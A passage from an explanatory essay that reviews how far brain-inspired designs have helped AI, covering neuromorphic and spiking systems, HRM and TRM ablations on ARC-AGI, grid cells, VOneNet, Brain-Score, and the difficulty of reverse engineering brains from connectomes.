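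Elvin Hajizada and his colleagues achieved a much bigger gain on a smaller task, in which Loihi 2 learned to recognise new objects from a few examples, one after another. Each update took 0.05 millijoules, against 281 for the best alternative they tried on a small graphics chip, a 5,600-fold difference. The system adjusted stored examples of each category, while a network trained beforehand did the harder work of extracting visual features. The system also retained old categories without replaying them, so it may suit a robot that has to keep learning, but training a language model this way is unlikely to save energy by the same ratio.

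Spiking models on ordinary hardware are growing faster. SpikingBrain, which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced in 2025, has versions with 7 and 76 billion parameters. In the smaller one, about 69% of activations were silent. Given 4 million tokens of input, it began answering more than 100 times sooner than a standard model. But much of that speed came from a form of attention that needs less computation. The team also ran the model on conventional graphics chips and only estimated what a spiking chip would save.

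A model that uses spikes doesn't necessarily learn like a brain. *URCHIN* (2026), a spiking language model entered in all three tracks of the latest BabyLM competition, learns by backpropagation alone. Backpropagation needs a slope to follow, and an all-or-nothing spike doesn't provide one, so designers of spiking networks usually substitute a smooth curve during training.

### What a builder can act on

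The brain offers its clearest guidance on energy use. Hardware can save energy by skipping computation for inactive units and by storing weights next to the circuits that use them. Engineers can apply both principles without a theory of intelligence. Zador and colleagues hope that these principles will eventually lead to a machine that is as capable as today's largest clusters but draws less than a kilowatt. The results so far support using the approach in robots and portable devices that learn on battery power, but they provide little evidence about whether it would make a large model more capable.

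The gap in data matters more for AGI but gives much less specific guidance. Children learn language from a tiny fraction of the words used to train large language models, but imitating the outward features of childhood has achieved little in the BabyLM challenge. The size of the genome at least narrows the search. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, including the instructions for the rest of the body, so evolution can't have supplied anything like the finished weights of a large model, though it could have supplied wiring rules, learning rules and loss functions.

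Carlsmith's estimate offers no comparable lead. If it is roughly right, developers already have enough computing power and lack the algorithm, but if the brain needs a million times more, they lack both. No measurement available today can distinguish the two cases.

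## Testing whether the brain-derived part of a model matters

When a model presented as brain-inspired scores well, the inspiration may not be the reason. A new model usually differs from older ones in many ways at once, and most of those differences have nothing to do with the brain. To find out which ones matter, researchers run an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see what changes.

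### The matched control

A fair test replaces the brain-derived part with an ordinary component that has the same number of weights, and gives both versions the same data, computation and tuning. Deleting the part instead would leave a model with fewer weights that does less computation, so it would probably get worse whatever the part was modelled on. If the brain-inspired model scores 40% and the matched control scores 39%, the biology has added about one point, and even that may be luck, because two runs of the same model from different random starting weights can differ by as much. For networks that copy an animal's wiring, the usual control shuffles the connections.

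A model that fails this test can still be good, but for reasons other than the biology. Anyone who wants to build on it needs to know those reasons.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 a model with only 27 million weights attracted millions of views on social media. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, modelled it on the human cortex, where higher areas work slowly on abstract problems and lower areas handle details quickly. HRM, as they called it, has a slow module and a fast one, each a small transformer. If x is the puzzle, and z_L and z_H are the states of the fast and slow modules, then

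z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) after every T steps

With T = 2 and two cycles, the order is fast, fast, slow, fast, fast, slow. The model then reads an answer from z_H. It can repeat this procedure up to 16 times, starting each round from the previous round's final states. Training updates the weights after every round, and the model learns when it can stop.

The team tested HRM on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from two or three pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. HRM trained from scratch on about 1,000 tasks and scored 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger language model. An ordinary transformer of HRM's size scored 21%, but it lacked HRM's learned stopping mechanism, so nobody could tell from this comparison how much the two speeds had contributed.

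Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with a mouse's cortex. They used the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a network's activity spreads over:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λᵢ is the variance in one direction, so activity that varies equally in ten directions has a PR of 10. After training on Sudoku, the slow module had a PR of about 90 and the fast one about 30, a ratio of about 3, compared with about 2.25 between high and low areas of mouse cortex. In an untrained HRM, the two modules had nearly equal PRs. Wang and colleagues saw this as a sign that HRM had discovered a principle of brain organisation, but acknowledged that the evidence was only correlational.

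### What produced HRM's score

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported its own test of HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The model scored 32% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor. The 32% score is impressive for a model of this size and suggests that HRM had not simply overfitted to the public tasks.

The testers then replaced both modules with one ordinary transformer of the same total size and changed nothing else. Without any tuning, the transformer scored within about five percentage points of HRM. HRM does more computation with the same number of weights, which may explain some of the gap.

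The repeated rounds mattered much more than the two-speed design. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that the two-speed design raised accuracy from 35.7% to 39.0%, while repeated correction raised it from 19% to 39%.

Wang and colleagues also gave biological reasons for HRM's rounds, comparing repeated correction to the rhythms that regulate when brains learn. But a builder could have got the rounds, the useful part of HRM, from the machine-learning literature. ARC Prize points out that the Universal Transformer, an engineering design from 2018, already had a refinement loop and a way to decide when to stop.

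ARC Prize also found that HRM mostly learned the specific puzzles it would be tested on. Its training data included the worked examples from those puzzles, though not the answers it had to produce. When HRM was trained only on those examples, without any other tasks, its score fell only from 41% to 31%. HRM identifies each puzzle by a label and can't attempt one whose label wasn't in its training data, which is a severe limitation for a model presented as a step toward general reasoning.

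### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, built the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which keeps the repeated rounds of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) but drops its biological rationale. TRM has a single two-layer network with 7 million weights. It scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM. ARC Prize gave the work first place in its 2025 paper awards.

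She also had a simpler explanation for the two states. The "slow" state z_H is the model's current draft of the answer, and the "fast" state z_L is its working notes. This might also explain the resemblance to mouse cortex, because a state that has to hold a different finished Sudoku for each puzzle would vary in more directions as the number of puzzles grows.

Her ablations used difficult Sudoku puzzles, with 1,000 for training and 423,000 for testing:

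| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate fast and slow networks | 82.4% |
| TRM with working notes split into several features | 77.6% |
| TRM with HRM's shortcut for gradients | 56.5% |
| HRM | 55.0% |

HRM's shortcut of backpropagating errors through only the last step of each module hurt its performance the most. Wang and colleagues defended the shortcut partly by arguing that a brain is unlikely to store and replay a long history of its activity. TRM backpropagates through a whole cycle of steps, which is less like a brain, and solves 31 percentage points more of the puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau warns that her choices may not be best for other datasets. One of them, replacing attention with a simpler layer, worked well on Sudoku but badly elsewhere.

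Later work has mostly accepted the ablations. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) attributes HRM's gains largely to recurrence rather than hierarchy. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) analyzes HRM's two modules as one and raises the model's Sudoku accuracy from 54.5% to 96.9% by other means.

General-purpose models have since scored far higher than both systems on ARC-AGI-1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 a task, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports 97.5% for Anthropic's model. HRM cost $1.48 a task on the hidden set, although that included training it. HRM and TRM still perform remarkably well for their size. The refinement loop may be worth copying where data is scarce, but there is little reason to copy the two speeds.

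### Grid cells

As a rat explores a room, each grid cell in its entorhinal cortex fires at many places that form a regular triangular pattern. Neuroscientists have long suspected that these cells help with path integration, which is tracking one's position from speed and direction alone.

In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind gave a recurrent network a simulated rat's speed and direction and trained it to predict the activity of simulated head-direction cells and place cells, which fire in one location. Some of the network's units developed grid-like patterns. The team then built the network into an agent that had to find goals in mazes. This agent did better than agents without grid-like units and took shortcuts when doors opened. Silencing the most grid-like units hurt the agent's performance more than silencing others. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent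 neural networks* (2018) reported similar patterns. Since nobody had put the grids in by hand, they looked like a natural solution that had developed in both brains and artificial networks.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete disputed this in 2022. They trained many networks on path integration while varying the design choices. Most learned to track position well, but few developed grids. Whether grids appeared depended heavily on how the researchers had designed the simulated place cells that the network had to predict. A favourable design surrounded each cell's preferred location with a ring of reduced activity of a suitable width. A target of this shape favours patterns that repeat at one particular spacing, so the designers had in effect chosen much of the grid.

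Defenders of the trained networks replied that their theory had already predicted which targets would produce grids. The two sides then exchanged papers, several of which appear in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theories. Both sides can be right about the networks, since the critics object to the inference that path integration by itself leads to grids. Their results are strong evidence against that inference. In 2023, Mikkel Lepperød and colleagues silenced units in one such network and found that path integration depended on units with band-like patterns but still worked without the grid-like ones.

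Banino's agent still navigated better than its rivals. Engineers can conclude that training an agent to track its own position may help it navigate. A network can learn to track its position without grid cells, so there is no reason to insist on them.

### VOneNet

A biological component did help in VOneNet. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues built it by replacing the first layers of standard image classifiers with a fixed model of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. The model's filters imitate Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells. They respond to edges of various sizes and orientations, in proportions taken from neural recordings in monkeys. The model also adds random noise like that of real neurons. The rest of the network trains in the usual way.

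Adding the V1 front end to a common 50-layer network raised its image classification accuracy under adversarial attack from 16.4% to 51.1%. In such an attack, someone who knows the network's weights computes tiny changes to an image to mislead the network. But accuracy on images with ordinary damage, such as blur and fog, rose only from 38.8% to 40.0%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 75.6% to 71.7%.

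The team removed parts of the front end one at a time and found that several contributed, and that the noise was especially important against attacks. Engineers have used random noise as a defence without reference to neurons, so some of the benefit may not need the biology. Training a network directly on attacked images protected it from attacks about as well as the front end did, but reduced its accuracy on clean images more.

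A 2021 follow-up by some of the same researchers described the gains on ordinary image damage as small, and found that different versions of the front end helped with different kinds of damage. Large vision models trained on far more images have since become much better at handling blur and noise, and no leading one is known to use a fixed model of V1. Adversarial attacks remain a problem for AI vision, so builders have more reason to try the idea for security than for higher accuracy.

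### A planner modelled on the hippocampus

The best-known new case of 2026 comes from Wolfgang Maass's group at Graz University of Technology. *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines three mechanisms that brains probably use for planning: a cognitive map, which represents how situations relate to one another as if they were places; random sampling of possible actions; and building plans out of reusable parts.

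The map comes from earlier work in the same group. It turns observations o and actions a into points and steps in a shared space, using two matrices Q and V, and learns to predict what each action will lead to:

Qo_next ≈ Qo + Va

A simple local rule changes the matrices whenever the prediction is wrong, so the learner doesn't need backpropagation. To plan, it compares each available step with the direction of the goal. Suppose the goal is three units to the right and one unit up. A step to the right scores 3 and a step up scores 1, so the learner usually goes right. The same arithmetic works when the learner moves between arrangements of building blocks instead of places. Stöckl, Yang and Maass (2024) reported in *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan* that this method worked almost as well as the best offline planning algorithms in AI.

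Neuroscience News' *Brain-Inspired AI Uses Cognitive Maps* reports that the 2026 version navigated a two-dimensional space and an abstract one, and assembled and took apart silhouettes made of blocks. It can also adapt to a changed situation without retraining. The university's announcement emphasises that the model uses much less energy than deep networks or large language models. That comparison can't show that the biology matters, because an ordinary planning program such as A*, which searches for the shortest route, also uses a tiny fraction of a language model's power. A controlled test would give a conventional planner the same experience and let it examine the same number of steps, then compare success rates and energy use on the same chip.

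Maass says the work is at a relatively early stage, and the group does not intend it to rival language models. Its more plausible use is in small robots, where saving power would help even if the plans were no better.

### How researchers score similarity to a brain

Researchers can also test Gershman's idea that a match with the brain is a promising sign by checking whether whole networks become more brain-like as they improve.

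Brain-Score, a public benchmark for vision models, uses this method. Researchers show the same images to monkeys and to a network, and record the activity of neurons in the monkeys and units in the network. They fit a linear formula that predicts each neuron's response from the units' activities aⱼ:

predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + c

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, fitted the weights on 90% of 2,560 images and measured the correlation between predicted and real responses on the other 10%. They repeated this ten times. Neurons respond differently to repeated showings of the same picture, so they then divided the correlation by the highest value the data would allow. For example, a correlation of 0.4 with a limit of 0.8 would give a score of 0.5. They scored behaviour separately, by whether the network confused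 the same objects as primates did.

A good score means that a simple formula can predict the neurons' activity from information in the network, but not that the network computes that information the way the brain does.

### The early convergence and its end

Early results were encouraging. About a year after AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, Dan Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects had units that responded much like neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area. Networks trained only to classify objects predicted the neurons' responses better than networks trained on the neural data. For several years, more accurate networks also tended to be more brain-like.

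Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that models' similarity to the brain, as measured by Brain-Score, rose with their accuracy on ImageNet photographs only until accuracy reached about 70%. At that point, the models explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that, more accurate models scored lower. The model at the turning point was a recurrent network with a V1 front end like VOneNet's.

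The same reversal appeared in a second set of recordings, using hundreds of models from a public library, 111 of which matched human accuracy. EVA-02, a 2023 model with better-than-human accuracy, was no more similar to the monkeys' neurons than a small network from 2019. The most accurate models also relied on parts of the image that people did not consider important, such as backgrounds or watermarks.

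Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks themselves, so that they could separate the effects of size, data and design. With C as training computation in units of 10¹³ FLOP, they fitted these curves:

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

On the first curve, increasing computation a hundredfold, from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP, raises the neural score only from 0.42 to 0.45. The second curve has no limit below 1, but it rises so slowly that a behavioural score of 0.9 would take around 10³² FLOP, hundreds of thousands of times the estimate for Grok 4. That extrapolation goes far beyond the data, so it is better evidence of how slowly the behavioural score rises than of the level it eventually reaches.

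They also found that built-in structure, such as convolution or recurrence, made networks more brain-like when training data was limited, but the advantage shrank as the data grew. This may be why brain-like designs look better in small academic experiments than in commercial systems, and they may be worth using where training examples are expensive.

Linsley and colleagues also trained networks to rely on the same parts of an image as people do, which made the networks more similar to monkey neurons and changed how they responded to adversarial attacks. Developers can therefore make a model more brain-like on purpose, but improving its accuracy no longer has that effect by itself. They also cannot safely assume that a more brain-like model is more accurate, since a laboratory that had chosen its vision models by Brain-Score would have rejected some of the most accurate ones.

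### Language models

Studies of language compare models with brain scans of people reading or listening. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes several that found larger models more similar to the brain. But larger models also have more internal numbers from which to fit a prediction of the scans. When one group compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and dimensions, the apparent benefit of size shrank or even reversed.

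*The Platonic Brain* (2026) tested another explanation, that brain scans and a model's activity can look alike because both change smoothly over time, even when their contents are unrelated. The researchers compared each similarity score with a baseline that kept the smoothness but broke the match in timing. Within each family of models, the baseline rose with model size almost exactly as the real score did. The similarity was often real, but it grew with model size because of the shared smoothness.

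*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that models with 3 billion parameters predicted brain activity as well as those with 7 to 14 billion. Compressing models damaged their grammar and their handling of longer passages but did not consistently make them worse at predicting brain activity, so a developer who tracked only that measure could miss a serious loss of ability.

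*fMRI-LM* (2025) cites a study in which models' similarity to the brain was strongly correlated with performance and rose before new abilities appeared during training. If that holds up, measuring this similarity could give early warning of what a model is about to learn. But a correlation can't show that making a model more brain-like would make it more capable. To test that, researchers have to change the similarity directly. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to be less like the brain. In one experiment with BERT, an older language model, similarity dropped significantly for six participants, but the model's ability to predict text didn't change significantly. Prediction therefore doesn't seem to depend on this kind of similarity, although other language skills still might.

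### The NeuroAI Turing test

A score of 0.48 sounds low, but two monkeys' brains aren't identical either. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose judging models by that standard. The team, which includes Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, would require a model to match an animal's behaviour and also to be as close to each brain as the brains are to one another. If M measures the difference between two sets of responses, researchers compare

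- M(brain i, brain j) for every pair of animals
- M(model, brain i) for every animal

The model passes the neural part if a statistical test can't distinguish the two sets of differences and the model's differences aren't systematically larger.

Some models already come close to this standard. On a classic set of recordings from inferotemporal cortex, they reach about 90% of the similarity between animals, and results for mouse visual cortex are nearly as good. A model can come this close and still have a low Brain-Score. Suppose it predicts a neuron's responses with a correlation of 0.45, the neuron's own consistency is 0.9, and another monkey's brain predicts the responses with a correlation of 0.5. The model then scores 50% relative to the neuron's consistency and 90% relative to the other monkey. Part of the levelling off may therefore mean that there is little left to learn from the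 old recordings. That can't so easily explain why similarity falls in the most accurate models.

The statistical test is weak with few animals. Three monkeys give three brain-to-brain differences and three model-to-brain differences. Even if all of the model's differences are larger, a standard two-sided rank test gives a p-value of 0.1, above the usual 0.05 threshold for a detectable difference. The requirement that the model's differences not be systematically larger helps, but researchers would still need more animals to be confident in a pass.

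Matching a single brain area may also be too easy a test. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compares the pattern of similarity across many visual regions, and a model can fail this comparison even when its score for a single region equals the best score.

The behavioural half of the test is an awkward target for AGI builders, because a model that outperforms every person would be easy to distinguish from a person. The neural half is more useful for finding gaps. Feather and colleagues report that, in an experiment on predicting what will happen next in a moving scene, the best models matched activity in an animal's dorsomedial frontal cortex far less closely than other animals did.

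## Why brains are hard to reverse engineer

To borrow a principle from the brain, researchers first have to find it by reverse engineering. This means working out what the parts of a finished system do and how they produce behaviour together, without having its plans. A builder who only wants a good idea can tolerate gaps in the explanation that would ruin an attempt to copy the whole brain.

### Neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor

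Neuroscientists can rarely check whether they have explained a brain area correctly, because nobody knows the right answer. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) avoided this problem by applying the field's standard methods to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. The Apple I computer used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version.

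Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and traced its wiring, much as neuroscientists trace a connectome. Software could use this map of 3,510 transistors to simulate the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated the transistors as neurons and the start-up of each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a "behaviour". They had complete recordings and could damage any part of the chip, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

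They also knew what a good explanation would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded instruction might send two numbers from small stores called registers to a circuit that adds them. The chip saves the result and fetches the next instruction. None of the methods recovered this description.

They began with lesions, removing one transistor at a time and checking whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game, because they belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that only that game needed during start-up. A careless researcher might conclude that one of these transistors was specific to Donkey Kong. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes a similar point with a fictional neuropsychologist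 who studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She correctly finds that the video card is necessary for a picture, but still doesn't know how a computer works.

Next they measured tuning curves, which show how a neuron's firing rate varies with some feature of the world. They counted a spike each time a transistor switched on, and compared the spike rate with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, although none of the five they examined had a direct role in setting it. The tuning probably arose because the chip was doing different things at different stages of the game.

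Two methods looked for connections. One grouped the transistors by their wiring, as neuroscientists do to find types of cell. It separated transistors that store information from others that mostly invert a signal, which was a real if modest success, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The other method, Granger causality, asks whether the past of one signal X helps to predict another signal Y. It compares two formulas:

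Y_t ≈ Σ_k a_k Y_(t−k)

Y_t ≈ Σ_k a_k Y_(t−k) + Σ_k b_k X_(t−k)

X "Granger-causes" Y if the past values of X and Y together predict Y better than Y's past values alone. Applied to the average activity of different regions of the chip, this method correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which collects results. It missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the chip was running the video game Pitfall.

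Finally, they tried dimension reduction, which summarises the activity of many units with a few underlying signals. If A is a table with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment, the method looks for two much smaller tables with no negative entries, such that

A ≈ WH

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reduces the activity of a chip's transistors during Space Invaders to six signals over time and measures how strongly each transistor followed each signal. Some of the signals matched the chip's clock, and one matched the switch between reading from memory and writing to it. Both are important to how the chip works, but knowing that they exist doesn't explain how it carries out an instruction.

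Jonas and Kording already had all the data, so more would not have helped. They concluded that neuroscience's methods might not lead to understanding, however much data researchers record.

### What the chip leaves out

Some differences between microprocessors and brains make the test unfair to neuroscience. Designers of a general-purpose chip deliberately use the same few circuits for every program, so looking for parts that belong to one game was bound to mislead. Brains are more specialised. Damage to the first visual area of a person's cortex causes blindness, which reveals something about what the area is for. Jonas and Kording accept that a large mammalian brain has far more specialised parts than their chip, but they reply that the chip should have been easier to understand in most other ways, because it has one kind of component, no randomness and only a few thousand parts.

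Jonas and Kording also gave their methods little chance to succeed. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the three games, and the games exercised many functions at once, whereas neuroscientists try to design experiments that isolate one. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that lesions would have taught them more if the processor had been repeating a single arithmetic operation.

Neuroscientists have worked out some circuits, including the one barn owls use to locate sounds. In the 1990s, theorists proposed that an animal could keep track of its heading with a ring of neurons, around which a patch of activity moves as the animal turns. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded such a patch moving around a ring-shaped structure in the fly's brain, and wiring diagrams later helped explain what moves it. Wiring diagrams also helped explain how the mouse's retina detects the direction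 of motion, although Randi and colleagues (2022) note in a preprint on worms that recordings of neural activity were critical too.

In these successes, unlike in the chip study, the researchers could say in advance what the circuit had to compute. In the fly's case, they also had a good guess at the mechanism before they had the wiring diagram. This fits Gershman's view that researchers need to know what pattern to look for. That need is less encouraging for AGI, because nobody can specify what a circuit for inventing a new concept has to compute as precisely as they can for a compass.

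### Many circuits, one rhythm

Even a complete wiring diagram may be compatible with many patterns of activity, and very different circuits can produce the same activity. The best evidence comes from the pyloric circuit, a well-understood circuit in the crab's stomach that produces a steady three-phase rhythm. According to *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, a group of pacemaker cells bursts first and inhibits two other kinds of neuron. Those neurons then fire on the rebound, one kind after the other. Their timing depends on how strongly they were inhibited and on their own membrane currents.

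In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder asked how precisely an animal has to set the circuit's parameters. They built a computer model with three cells and seven synapses, then tried 150 combinations of cells with 135,000 combinations of synaptic strengths:

150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits

About 450,000 of the model circuits, or 2%, produced a rhythm within the range recorded in real animals. Two circuits could have almost identical rhythms even though the strength of the same synapse differed several-fold between them.

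Later models gave similar results. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes artificial circuits that all fired in the same order with similar timing, even though seven of their 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of the allowed values. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that in real animals, many of the parameters that matter for the rhythm also differ two- to six-fold between individuals.

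Different circuits can produce the same output because a circuit has many more parameters than its output has features, as *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains. Suppose neurons A and B both excite neuron C, whose activity is 4. In one animal, A and B might contribute 2 each, while in another A might contribute 1 and B 3. Someone who records only C can't tell the two circuits apart, but if A dies, C's activity falls to 2 in the first animal and 3 in the second. Marder found the same thing in crabs, whose rhythms withstood large changes in temperature and acidity, but extreme changes made the circuits fail in different ways in different animals.

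A wiring diagram also leaves out some of what the pyloric rhythm depends on. It may give a rough idea of a synapse's strength, from its size or the number of contacts between two cells, but it doesn't show which currents flow through each cell's membrane. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that the rhythm tolerates changes in its synapses better than changes in those currents. Someone trying to emulate the circuit from its wiring alone would therefore lack measurements of the currents, to which the rhythm is more sensitive.

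### What a few recordings can add

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much a connectome leaves open, using pairs of artificial networks. A "teacher" network stands for the brain. A "student" network gets the teacher's wiring but has to guess the properties of its neurons. In a common way of writing such a network, the state xᵢ of each neuron changes according to

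τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ f(gⱼxⱼ + bⱼ)

where τ sets the speed of change. The student knows the connection strengths Jᵢⱼ but not each neuron's gain gⱼ, which sets how strongly it reacts, or its bias bⱼ, which shifts the point at which it responds. With 1,000 neurons, it would know up to a million connection strengths and lack only 2,000 other numbers.

Those missing numbers matter because a student with the right wiring can often perform the teacher's task with different activity inside, according to the preprint *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. But when Beiran and Litwin-Kumar trained the student to match the recorded activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, it could predict the activity of the unrecorded ones well above chance, which it couldn't do without the connectome. They tried this with two networks based on real fly wiring, one from the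 larva's motor system and one from the adult's head-direction system.

The number of recordings needed depends on how many independent patterns the network's activity contains, not on how many neurons it has. If that carries over to real brains, researchers could study a large circuit with simple activity by recording a small fraction of its cells. They can also use the theory to choose which cells to record. However, a real brain is harder to reverse engineer than the teacher network, because the student already has exactly the right equations for the teacher and lacks only some of the numbers in them.

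Knowing what a circuit does can make up for a lack of recordings from its neurons. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network using the wiring of the part of a fly's brain that detects motion. They then used deep learning to find the unknown properties of its neurons by training the whole network to detect motion in videos. The predicted activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. They also found that this method is more likely to work when neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in brains. The method can explain how a circuit does its job, but researchers must already know what that job is, so they can't readily use it to discover what an unfamiliar circuit is for.

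The crab results are good news for a builder who only wants to borrow a principle, because they suggest that the principle works without getting every number right. A pacemaker that inhibits two followers will produce a rhythm at any of hundreds of thousands of settings. This variety is a much bigger problem for someone who wants to copy a particular animal, since a copy that matches the animal under ordinary conditions may behave differently under stress.

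### Signals that bypass the wiring

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a nearly complete map of their connections since 1986, which makes it the best place to test how well wiring predicts activity. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) altered worms so that a pulse of light would activate any chosen neuron. They held each worm still, activated one neuron every 30 seconds and used a fluorescent protein to see which others responded. The protein shows a neuron's calcium level, which rises when the neuron is active. In 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

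By a strict statistical test, 1,310 pairs of neurons (6%) were functionally connected, meaning that activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. Many other pairs showed occasional responses that were too inconsistent to pass the test.

The team simulated the worm's head to find out what the wiring predicted. They took the connections from the map, estimated from gene activity whether each one excites or inhibits, and made standard assumptions about timing. The simulation had some success. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to respond more strongly, and directly connected pairs were more likely to be functionally connected.

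But the predicted sizes of the responses were poor. The team measured the fit by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average response for every pair scores 0. The wiring-based prediction scored below 0, so it was less accurate than using the average. One possible reason is that the map doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits. The neuron AFD, for instance, has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY but excites it. The team therefore fitted the strengths and signs of the mapped connections to the measurements, without adding any new connections. The fit improved but remained poor.

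Some of the missing signals travel outside the synapses. Neurons can release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues tested for this in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally. In ordinary worms, activating a neuron called RID produced strong responses in three kinds of neuron that it should hardly affect, judging by the wiring. RID has no direct synapse onto any of them, and the shortest indirect routes rely on contacts found in only one of four mapped worms. In the mutants, the responses were weaker or absent. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in ordinary worms but not in the mutants. That is probably an undercount, because a pair that also communicates through synapses would not have been counted.

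Most researchers had thought of neuropeptides mainly as slow modulators that change how readily neurons respond. In these pairs of neurons, neuropeptides acted about as fast as other signals.

The mismatch between wiring and activity may be smaller in nature than in this experiment. The genetic changes slowed the worms to an average of 0.02 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, so their signalling may have been abnormal too. Wrong assumptions in the simulation could also explain part of the mismatch. But the evidence for it doesn't come from the simulation alone, since many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse had no measurable functional connection. Neuropeptides may matter less for fast signals in mammals, because they must drift much further in a larger brain.

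The experiment also suggests measuring the signals directly as a remedy. A model built from the measured responses predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than any model built from the wiring. Other researchers now use the atlas to test their simulations. For example, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* stimulates its model's neurons one at a time and compares the resulting map with the real one.

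Scaling this up would be demanding but not absurd. A fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, so activating each one once, at 30-second intervals, would take 49 days, which researchers could divide among many flies. Measuring the responses would be harder, because nobody has yet recorded from every neuron in a fly's brain at once.

### The complexity brake

Even with all the measurements, the explanation of a brain might be enormously long. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who paid for a large brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made this argument in a 2011 essay. They were replying to Ray Kurzweil, who expected AI to overtake human intelligence by about 2045. Their argument, which they called the complexity brake, was that the deeper scientists look into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, so progress slows as understanding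 grows.

An engineer divides a machine into parts with separate jobs and few connections between them, because otherwise nobody could design or repair it. Evolution doesn't have this constraint and keeps whatever works, including side effects and parts that do several jobs at once. On one view, a computer is mostly a few elements repeated billions of times, whereas evolution has refined each structure in the brain separately, so understanding one structure would give little help with the next.

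In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure a reprogrammable chip to distinguish a low tone from a high one. The final circuit worked, but some of the cells it needed had no wired path to the output. They seemed to influence their neighbours through the physical properties of the chip, much as RID influences neurons that it has no synapse with. A human engineer would have avoided such effects, and they made the circuit very hard to explain.

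Still, the brain can't consist entirely of separately refined structures, because the genome has no room to specify them one by one. Large parts of the cortex also look much alike. Kurzweil made roughly this reply to Allen. It limits how much of the brain's detail could have evolved, but not how much a brain acquires by learning.

### Simple rules behind complicated brains

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, a co-author of the microprocessor study, used this distinction in a 2019 reply. A programmer can write the code to build and train an image-recognition network in fewer than 100 lines. The trained network has millions of weights, which together describe what thousands of kinds of object look like, and the weights may have no short description. Anyone who wants to understand the network should therefore study the code. Lillicrap and Kording suggested that, similarly, the rules by which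 a brain develops and learns may be far simpler than the brain itself.

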